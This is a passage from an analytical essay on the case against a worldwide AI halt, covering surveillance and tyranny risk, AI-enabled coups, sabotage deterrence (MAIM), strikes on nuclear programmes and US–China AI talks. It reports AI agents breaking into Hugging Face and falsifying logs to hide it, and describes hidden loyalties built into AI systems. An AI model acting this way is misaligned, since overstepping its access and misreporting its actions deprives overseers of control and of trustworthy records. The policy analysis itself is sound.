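His argument about timing is more controversial. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, while a black ball might come with only days or hours of warning. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He concedes that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later tyrant would only have to switch on. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic, and that even some increase in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting. MIRI's plan to build the machinery for a halt before it is needed involves the same gamble, with much less at stake.

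### Objections to the hypothesis

The case for worldwide surveillance assumes that a black ball is possible, that people could not recognise the danger beforehand or build a defence in time, and that the surveillance would remove more danger than it creates. Critics have attacked all of these premises.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of the paper, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs or computer hacking. He cites Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar and that heavier weapons needed large support teams. This is fair evidence against a steady trend but weaker evidence against a black ball, which might break suddenly from the trend, as the easy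 bomb would have done in 1933.

Hanson also objects that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for unfamiliar dangers. He worries that extreme cases lead to bad policy, because it's very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. This objection seems right, and Bostrom can't answer it in his paper because he examines only one side.

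The astronomer Milan Ćirković challenges the premise that nobody can tell whether a technology will be catastrophic before inventing it. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map possible technologies and their dependencies, like the technology trees in strategy games, so that governments can spot dangerous branches early and avoid them. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals rather than a criticism. The idea is appealing, but Ćirković has little evidence that anyone could draw such a map, and he puts the burden of proof on those who say it's impossible. A good map might also help people who want the dangerous technology.

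In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok disputes the premise that a defence would come too late. He argues that most dangerous technologies will have antidotes. For example, cheap vaccines and better protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without anyone watching every laboratory. If so, he says, wider and faster progress is safer, because an antidote has more chances to arrive before the danger or along with it.

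Faster drawing helps modestly in a simple example. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, the two sometimes come out together, and the chance that the black ball comes first falls to about 45%. Tabarrok adds that faster drawing also shortens the wait for a late antidote. But a newly discovered vaccine protects no one until people have made and distributed it, while an attacker may need to use a weapon only once.

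Tabarrok's strongest argument is about the surveillance itself. He points out that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's. A world government with total surveillance would have to keep power before it could do anything else, so it would have a reason to look for dissent as well as bombs. Some of his examples are wars of conquest, which a world government might prevent. The Cambodian case is harder to answer, because that regime killed its own people and was removed by a foreign army, which would not exist under a world government.

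Ćirković adds that surveillance might create some of the people it was meant to catch. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He argues that creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people, and that their growing number would seem to justify still more surveillance.

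The only detailed support Bostrom offers for this effect is the novel. His assumptions also imply that the effect would have to be large to matter. He suggests that a new weapon might be about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. On that assumption, the number of malicious people needed to devastate civilisation could lie anywhere within a range of about four powers of ten. Doubling the number of malicious people covers only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would raise the chance of devastation by roughly 8 percentage points. If a tyranny increased their number tenfold, the chance would rise by about 25 points. The same reasoning explains why Bostrom expects little from persuading half of the malicious people to give up.

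### Why AI doesn't yet fit the panopticon

In a footnote, Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as a Type 2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and letting a more reckless rival take the lead. The dangerous actors in such a race are a few companies and governments, acting from ordinary motives such as profit and fear of falling behind.

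Watching the whole population would do almost nothing about this race, which in Bostrom's account most closely matches real nuclear weapons, not the easy bomb. Bostrom says better domestic surveillance might make Type 2a dangers worse, because states with more control over their own people have often fought bloodier wars. Addressing the race requires enforceable agreements between states, which inspectors can for now check by counting chips instead of watching people.

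AI would pose a Type 1 danger, like the easy bomb, if one person with a few chips could train a dangerous model, or if the weights of such a model leaked. Agreements between states would then no longer be enough, and the argument for watching individuals would apply in full. A halt would postpone worldwide surveillance if it kept dangerous AI expensive, but could end up requiring that surveillance if it did not.

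People also disagree about whether the race is a coordination problem. A developer who believes that superintelligence is safe would build it even without rivals. If he were wrong, the disaster would be closer to Type 0, and a treaty would prevent it only if governments overruled him. A halt would often require overruling developers, since many leading researchers don't share the fear of extinction.

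### Could a tyranny last forever?

The critics' most serious claim is that controls on AI might lead to lock-in, a political order so entrenched that nobody can change it from within. A temporary dictatorship, by contrast, could kill millions of people without being an existential catastrophe.

The economist Bryan Caplan examined this danger in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, by asking why past totalitarian regimes had not lasted. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany. The Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors did not want to carry on in the same way. Richer and freer countries also gave people something to compare their own lives with, and sometimes somewhere to flee.

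Technology could weaken these limits. Better surveillance would make it easier to find opponents, and longer lives for rulers would delay the problem of succession. Caplan worried even more about world government, which would leave no foreign rival, no refuge and no better-run country to learn from. He estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

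| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country remains | 25% |

Caplan admitted that the figures involved guesswork. Together they imply at most about a one-in-five chance of a single world government, because a 25% risk in one-fifth of cases already accounts for the overall 5%. In his estimates, the risk is 250 times higher under a single world government than in a world with as many countries as today. He doesn't have the data to justify so precise a ratio, but his reason for expecting a large gap is sound.

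An AI halt would not create a world government. The countries that joined MIRI's treaty would keep their own armies, laws and any elections they held. But the treaty would remove the protection of having many independent countries in AI development, since it tries to stop every country from developing more capable AI, including those that never signed. A scientist who thought the ban was a mistake could not move to another country to prove it. Caplan's 25% is therefore too high as an estimate for a halt, but his 0.1% would be just as unsuitable.

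Matthew Barnett (not the MIRI researcher with the same surname) brought this worry into the AI debate in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He argued that an indefinite pause is a very different proposal from a brief one, because permanently stopping AI from advancing would require something like a global enforcement state. The falling cost of training supports his argument, since governments would have to police either ever smaller computers or much of computer science.

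The argument depends heavily on the controls being "indefinite". It is a strong objection to a ban meant to be permanent, such as the Sanders–Casar bill's ban on superintelligence, if that ban became worldwide, but a weak objection to a two-year pause. MIRI's treaty falls in between because it has no end date but is meant to end once researchers have solved the safety problem.

### How a race could concentrate power

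MIRI argues that uncontrolled AI is a greater threat to freedom than a halt to AI development. If one company or government reached superintelligence first and kept control of it, it might become more powerful than everyone else combined. A halt could prevent this kind of tyranny, which critics leave out if they count only the tyranny a halt could cause.

MIRI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who were not defending a treaty, described a plausible mechanism in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study for the research organisation Forethought. Today anyone who wants to seize power needs soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and many coups fail because some of them refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs might remove this protection. The study identifies three main dangers. The head of a government or company could make AI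 workers loyal to himself instead of to the law. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others, perhaps including the army, then use. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

Bostrom had raised a similar possibility in a note to his paper. If a centralised AI police force could suppress any resistance and robots could replace workers, a ruler would no longer have to fear that killing his subjects would start a revolt or ruin the economy. Bostrom added that the ruler might have less reason to kill them, since the police could keep him in power anyway and the robots would make everyone richer.

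This is a good argument for stopping the development of AI that can replace soldiers and officials, but a weaker one for expecting a halt to protect people from surveillance. MIRI's draft allows the use of existing models, which can already transcribe calls, recognise faces and sort through huge numbers of messages. A halt would keep AI at a level probably too low to run a robot army but high enough to support a capable secret police.

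The argument also assumes that the halt applies to governments. If a treaty shut down private laboratories while a few states carried on in classified programmes, those states would have sole access to the most capable AI, which is one of the three dangers described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. That outcome could be worse for political freedom than either an open race or a complete halt.

### Would a halt last?

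A halt would be unlikely to last forever. It would need continuous effort from many governments with other priorities, and any of the main powers could end it by leaving. The people who enforced it would retire, voters would elect governments that didn't share the original fear, and the benefits of better AI would stay tempting. Few treaties that require rivals to forgo something valuable have lasted for centuries.

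Some critics weaken their case by making two arguments that are in tension. Thierer, for example, argues that states will cheat on global controls and also that the controls could lead to global tyranny. Both could happen, but an authority too weak to find a hidden data centre is unlikely to maintain a lasting global tyranny. A more fragile halt carries less risk of permanent lock-in, but it also provides less safety.

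However, a government that had learned to track chips, question scientists and read researchers' messages could keep those powers after the halt ended and everyone had gone back to building AI. The American phone records programme continued for years after its purpose had become doubtful, even though nobody was planning a tyranny. The end of a halt would also be dangerous. If the treaty collapsed, each government would have a reason to race with whatever chips it held, and a state with most of the chips could gain the kind of lead that MIRI fears.

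### Two risks of tyranny

The two sides often talk past each other because they estimate different things. Critics such as Thierer and Matthew Barnett describe how likely tyranny is with sweeping controls. MIRI and *AI-Enabled Coups* describe how likely it is without them. The decision depends on the difference:

added risk = (chance of lasting tyranny with the halt) − (chance of lasting tyranny without it)

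Whether the danger of tyranny counts for or against a halt depends on whether a halt would lower or raise the chance of tyranny. Answering that takes evidence about the chance both with a halt and without one. None of Caplan's figures can be used for either chance, because he wasn't comparing policies on AI.

Whether a halt makes permanent tyranny more likely also depends on what would happen without one. A halt might well reduce the risk compared with an unrestrained race between two governments that each want superintelligence for military use. But it looks worse than a world in which several companies build AI under laws that stop any one person from controlling it. MIRI tends to make the first comparison and critics the second, though neither side can be sure which world would result without a halt.

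The difference isn't fixed, because the drafters of a treaty can change the chance of tyranny under it. Several features would matter most.

MIRI's draft treaty requires unanimity between the United States and China on the Executive Council, so neither could use the treaty body against the other. Their rivalry would make it hard for one person to take over the whole system, but it would give much less protection to their own citizens or to people in countries with no vote on the council. Even as rivals, the two governments might agree to let each other spy on domestic critics in the name of AI safety. Independent courts and council seats for other countries would offer some protection against this.

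Inspectors should have narrow powers, because one who can only count chips has less power to abuse than one who can read what people write using them. Bostrom also suggests a safeguard he calls structured transparency, in which a surveillance system can operate only if several independent parties approve, and each party sees only what it legitimately needs. Engineers could apply this to chip tracking long before anyone tried it on people. Bostrom says more study is needed to learn whether it would work in practice, and he warns that even a well-run system might inspire other governments to copy it without the safeguards.

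A treaty that bound governments, including their military and intelligence programmes, would reduce the danger that the enforcers kept the best AI for themselves. This is probably the most valuable of these features and the hardest to get, because those are the programmes that states most want to hide.

If all members must agree to end the halt, one government can prolong it indefinitely. The right to leave MIRI's treaty reduces this problem only a little, because the other members could first strip the departing country of the means to build superintelligence. A treaty that expired every few years unless all its members renewed it would be much harder to turn into a permanent tyranny. But any one government could then end the halt by refusing to renew it, and might do so at the wrong moment, for instance when it thought it was about to win the race.

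## Sabotage, strikes and the risk of war

The critics' third premise is about war as well as tyranny. Anyone who wants a worldwide halt to AI has to decide how to respond to a country that refuses, and the best-known suggestion is an air strike.

### The 2023 call for air strikes

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

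VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted governments to threaten nuclear attacks on countries that continued their research, but his article doesn't say that. Two days after it was published, he clarified that he meant striking the data centre with conventional weapons, even if the country that owned it had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. He still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. VICE's headline is closer to his view than its report is, because he expects advanced AI built under present conditions to kill everyone.

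Yudkowsky wanted the threat to be public because he thinks unclear threats helped start both world wars. If the allies meant to bomb a Russian data centre and Russia thought they were bluffing, the result could be nuclear war. He added that this would be true even if the data centre was harmless, since the allies would be acting on their beliefs. This supports the critics' case, because it means a mistaken fear of AI could cause a war as easily as a justified one.

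Yudkowsky accepts that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it never signed would be extraordinary, and he doesn't expect governments to adopt his plan. MIRI's later draft treaty also allows attack as a last resort.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might attack each other's AI projects without any treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this argument in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their reasoning has four steps:

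1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower every other state, perhaps even by disabling their nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise that it would use the technology peacefully, so they would treat the project as a threat to their survival.
3. They could disrupt the project, because it needs huge data centres, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.
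4. Each state would expect this and hold back from the most threatening work.

The threats form an escalation ladder. A government might begin by secretly spoiling a rival's training run, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Starting low on the ladder gives the rival a chance to back down.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, explains that under MAIM a state disrupts an AI project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating after an attack. The closest parallel it offers is the American effort to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

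*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates a prediction from a recommendation that is easily confused with it. The prediction is that the United States won't build superintelligence alone because China would threaten or attack the project. The recommendation is that the two countries should raise their capabilities slowly and together while each remains able to sabotage the other, which someone could think reckless even if they accept the prediction.

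MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. There must be a red line that everyone understands, that rivals can monitor, and that nobody can reach superintelligence without crossing. The threatening state must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threat must outweigh what the other side hopes to gain, and the other side must respond to incentives. MIRI finds problems with nearly all of these.

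### Seeing the red line

The main red line Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to react, since some people expect it to produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months to years.

A rival government may also never be able to tell exactly when its competitor crossed the line, because companies hand over research to AI gradually. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where an incoming missile is an unmistakable signal. The objection looks stronger now than it did in 2025. METR's estimate of November 2026, which attributed most of a recent acceleration to the use of AI in research, describes a company that has handed over part of its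 research but still has people involved.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But although everyone would notice if the grid failed, a foreign government might not notice that a laboratory's last human researchers had stopped making the decisions.

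AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on this difficulty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs to know what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think spying can supply enough information at first and inspections can come later. Spies could probably find a large data centre, but would have much more trouble learning how capable the model inside it was. A government that relied on spying could easily attack too early.

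### Effective but limited attacks

Sabotage may delay an AI project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to the last good one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached, according to MIRI. If an attack on a data centre destroyed 11% of the chips and the rest kept working, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days. Bombing could do far more damage, but it would be much harder to deny, and it would come too late if the developer had already copied a finished model elsewhere.

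MIRI's analysis also draws on a few simulated crises in which players represented the United States and China. The players often sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. The sample is tiny, but the outcome is plausible, and it isn't what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped for.

Suppose a government expects to gain *G* if it reaches superintelligence first, and to lose *C* through the attacks it suffers on the way. If *p* is the chance that the project succeeds anyway, the government has a reason to continue whenever

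*p* × *G* > *C*

If the gain is 50 times the loss, sabotage deters the government only if it cuts the chance of success below 2%. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who see a further weakness. If the worst that sabotage can do is destroy the project, the government may as well carry on, because giving up the project means losing it for certain.

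To make the threat strong enough, a rival would have to threaten something besides the project, such as power stations or military bases. MIRI warns that this would turn a fairly stable kind of deterrence into a far more dangerous one. MAIM needs an attack to work without starting a war, but a small attack may not be enough, and one that is large enough may start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that expects sabotage must spend heavily on protecting its project, which slows the project even if no attack comes. This is reasonable. They also argue that if the government ignores repeated warnings, other states will know that it is dangerous and can consider stronger action. But that describes how a crisis would grow, and it's unclear what "sober next steps" against a nuclear-armed country would be.

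The inequality also implies that fear of losing control of the system could hold a government back, as sabotage could, because its leaders would expect a smaller gain, or none. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reached a similar result in its model of self-interested states. A shared fear of the technology might therefore do more for peace than threats would.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

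Nobody has bombed a data centre to prevent superintelligence, but governments have attacked nuclear programmes for similar reasons. In 2010 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps published a study of the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found that states were more likely to do this if the two countries had fought before, if their foreign policies differed widely and if the target was highly autocratic.

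The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their interests often conflict. But the study covers only targets that had no nuclear weapons, so it doesn't directly show whether either would bomb the other now that both have them. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but decided against it shortly before China's first nuclear test in 1964.

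In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad. Yudkowsky cites the raid as a precedent and says that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But a 2011 study by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, which used Iraqi sources, found that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option but had no organised programme. Afterwards it had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later it was close to being able to build a bomb.

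The raid on Iraq doesn't support the argument Yudkowsky uses it for, because it destroyed a site that outsiders could watch and led Iraq to replace it with work they couldn't see. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, and Saddam might have started a weapons programme later anyway.

Researchers discovered the Stuxnet worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. About 1,000 centrifuges broke, but Iran replaced them within months and went on enriching uranium. The attack didn't start a war, which supports the idea that the lower steps of an escalation ladder can be fairly safe.

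Israel began a bombing campaign against Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The enrichment plants suffered heavy damage. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Iranian officials counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

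Before the war, the International Atomic Energy Agency could check Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium. The agency estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation in early July and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites but not to the bombed ones, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it could no longer verify the stockpile. It still couldn't when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Iran had already been restricting inspections for years, but the strikes made the problem much worse.

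Bombing destroyed a great deal of Iran's equipment but did not settle whether the country would get a nuclear weapon. Trump was still insisting that it must not when he met Xi Jinping in November 2026, seventeen months after the first strikes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

These cases suggest that an attack delays a project and makes the next one harder to find. Delay might be enough for someone who expected researchers to make AI safe within a few years. It would be much less useful if the attacked state moved its chips to hidden sites and expelled inspectors, because a halt depends on knowing where the chips are. AI chips are also easier to move than a reactor, although the electricity use of a cluster large enough for a leading model is hard to conceal.

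### The law of self-defence

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The exceptions are self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" (Article 51) and force authorised by the Security Council.

Many lawyers and governments accept that a state may also strike pre-emptively, when an attack is about to happen. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, said the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A preventive strike, meant to stop a danger that isn't yet imminent, generally fails this test. In 2004 a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general advised states facing such a danger to go to the Security Council instead.

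Bombing a data centre to stop a training run would usually be a preventive strike. Training a model isn't an armed attack, and an accident with the model would not easily count as one either. International law has a separate plea of necessity for states facing grave and imminent peril, but it doesn't excuse aggression. The Security Council could authorise a strike, but the United States, China and Russia could each veto it, so the Council could hardly act against the states most likely to build superintelligence.

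A treaty would not solve this problem, because it can't take away the Charter rights of a country that hasn't joined. MAIM faces a legal difficulty even if nobody attacks, because the International Court of Justice has said that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. The legal status of covert sabotage is less clear. Many experts would count a cyberattack that physically destroys equipment as a use of force, but they disagree about one that only corrupts data.

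Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the state trying to dominate everyone else is the aggressor, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect norms to change as governments come to understand the danger. That may happen, since the Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, with American support, while governments were divided over the 2025 strikes on Iran. But a rule that let states bomb whatever they forecast to be dangerous could also be used by Russia or China to justify an attack on a data centre in Virginia.

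### Harm to bystanders

Destroying one data centre would not stop a dangerous AI system that had already spread to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines three things a government could still try: exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to damage electronics with electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

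The first option could do immense harm to bystanders. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged satellites. Societies now rely far more on electronics, and a series of electromagnetic pulses meant to reach computers everywhere could also cut off power, water and hospital care in countries that had no part in the decision. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them. A global internet shutdown would leave the machines intact but still interrupt payments, food deliveries and emergency services. AI tools might do less damage if they worked as intended, but their users would be relying on one set of AI systems to destroy another.

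Governments would also need to know who was behind an attack. For RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. A real incident has shown why this is hard. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs, as VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. If such agents attacked a Chinese power grid, China might reasonably suspect the US government.

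These measures apply to a scenario in which controls have failed or never existed, so supporters of a halt can cite them as a reason to act early.

### Would a treaty make relations steadier?

A halt negotiated between governments could remove some of the reasons for sabotage, since each side could check that the other had stopped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as an example of rivals limiting a technology that might have upset deterrence. The treaty lasted thirty years. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a radar that violated it, and American satellites found the site. The two governments argued about it, without using force, until Moscow admitted the violation.

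But cheating on an AI halt might be more rewarding than cheating on an arms treaty. One forbidden radar would not have let the Soviet Union dominate the world, while a secret AI project could, on MIRI's view of superintelligence, give that power to whoever controlled it. A cheat could also get further ahead the more completely everyone else had stopped. Other countries might therefore see a minor violation as the start of a bid for supremacy, and the five days that the MIRI draft gives an accused country to respond leave little time to find out whether it is one.

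A halt would also change the balance of power. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both accepted the same limit on training, the United States would give up part of its lead in AI models and China would remain behind in chips. Each government could believe that the other had got the better deal. The side with fewer chips might also want to leave first, to avoid falling behind if the halt collapsed.

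**Inspections** can create security risks. Arms control scholars Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that agreements are rare because any monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal information that helps an enemy attack. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, and the inspection body lost much of its credibility when this came out in 1999. AI inspectors might see military software or trade secrets, and an enemy could use even a list of large data centres to choose targets.

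Hendrycks and Khoja see that kind of exposure as an advantage. They want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and advise states not to protect them so heavily that the protection looks like an escalation. It's hard to imagine a government agreeing to this for long, especially once banks, hospitals and the army rely on the same data centres. Tamper-proof chips that reveal less to inspectors would help, if engineers can build them.

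Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China alone might decide when to call for sanctions against other countries. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else, and India later built its own. Far more countries could have a similar grievance over AI, since nearly all of them want it for their economies. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads and would have no obvious reason to accept orders from Washington and Beijing. An agreement could therefore make war between the United States and China less likely while creating a new danger of war with another country.

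Agreements can also fail because a party no longer wants them, even when inspections show that the other side is complying. Under a deal concluded in 2015, Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted intrusive inspections, which repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and the bombing followed in 2025.

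### The danger of an unrestrained race

Rejecting a halt would not guarantee peace. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that most of the escalation risks people attribute to MAIM come from the race to superintelligence. Without inspections or agreed warnings, governments would know less about each other's projects and have more reason to fear a sudden breakthrough. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war to waiting for a rival to become unbeatable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also says that mutual threats of sabotage could become the default without anyone designing such a system.

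This is a serious point, but the race has not yet led to the predicted behaviour. In 2025 MIRI asked why governments weren't already openly sabotaging each other's AI projects, and suggested studying what would make them start. American controls on chip exports are the main hostile measure so far, and they fall well short of an attack. Perhaps governments don't yet believe that superintelligence is close, in which case the danger of war in an unrestrained race will grow as AI improves. Or perhaps they fear retaliation more than they fear the technology, in which case nuclear weapons may restrain them in an AI race too.

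Whether controls make war more likely depends a lot on which controls. A halt that the United States and China both wanted, with inspections that both trusted, would probably make a war between them less likely than an all-out race would. Threatening to bomb a nuclear-armed country that had never agreed to stop could easily make war more likely, and Yudkowsky says openly that he would accept that risk. Critics have a strong case against this last resort, but a much weaker one against the negotiations that might make it unnecessary. But supporters of a worldwide halt still need some way to deal with a country that resists every other kind of pressure.

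### The US–China talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, but not about a halt. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange would take place by November. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and China's just says "AI". The American name therefore doesn't mean that the two sides are negotiating limits on superintelligence.

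On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported.

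The warning channel could help with the kind of confusion that RAND's participants faced. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. But he said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

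A communication channel is also useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The competition over chips continues. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support at present. A shared alarm system is a much smaller step than letting each other's inspectors into data centres, and neither government has publicly offered to stop building more capable AI.

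## How uncertain the danger is

The critics' fourth premise is that the danger from AI is too uncertain to justify the loss of rights and the added risk of tyranny or war. Many of them call the danger "hypothetical", a word that can mean at least four things:

- *Unprecedented:* it has never happened.
- *Unmeasurable:* nobody can work out its probability from past frequencies.
- *Disputed:* experts disagree about it.
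- *Undemonstrated:* nobody has shown a mechanism that would bring it about.

At the end of 2026, an AI catastrophe is clearly unprecedented, unmeasurable and disputed. The lack of a precedent is weak evidence about how likely it is, because nobody would be left to record an extinction. It is less clear whether the danger is undemonstrated. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) collects many proposed mechanisms, the best known of which is a misaligned superintelligence.

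*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) divides one possible path to that outcome into steps: an AI system does something dangerous, this has serious effects, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to recover. Evidence for one step does not automatically support the others. Researchers have seen some of the early steps, but nobody has seen the later ones.

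### What AI researchers say

The best-known survey is by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

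As worded in the 2023 round, the main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It set no date, and people could survive disempowerment, so the answers aren't estimates of the chance that everyone will be dead by a particular year. In the latest round, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

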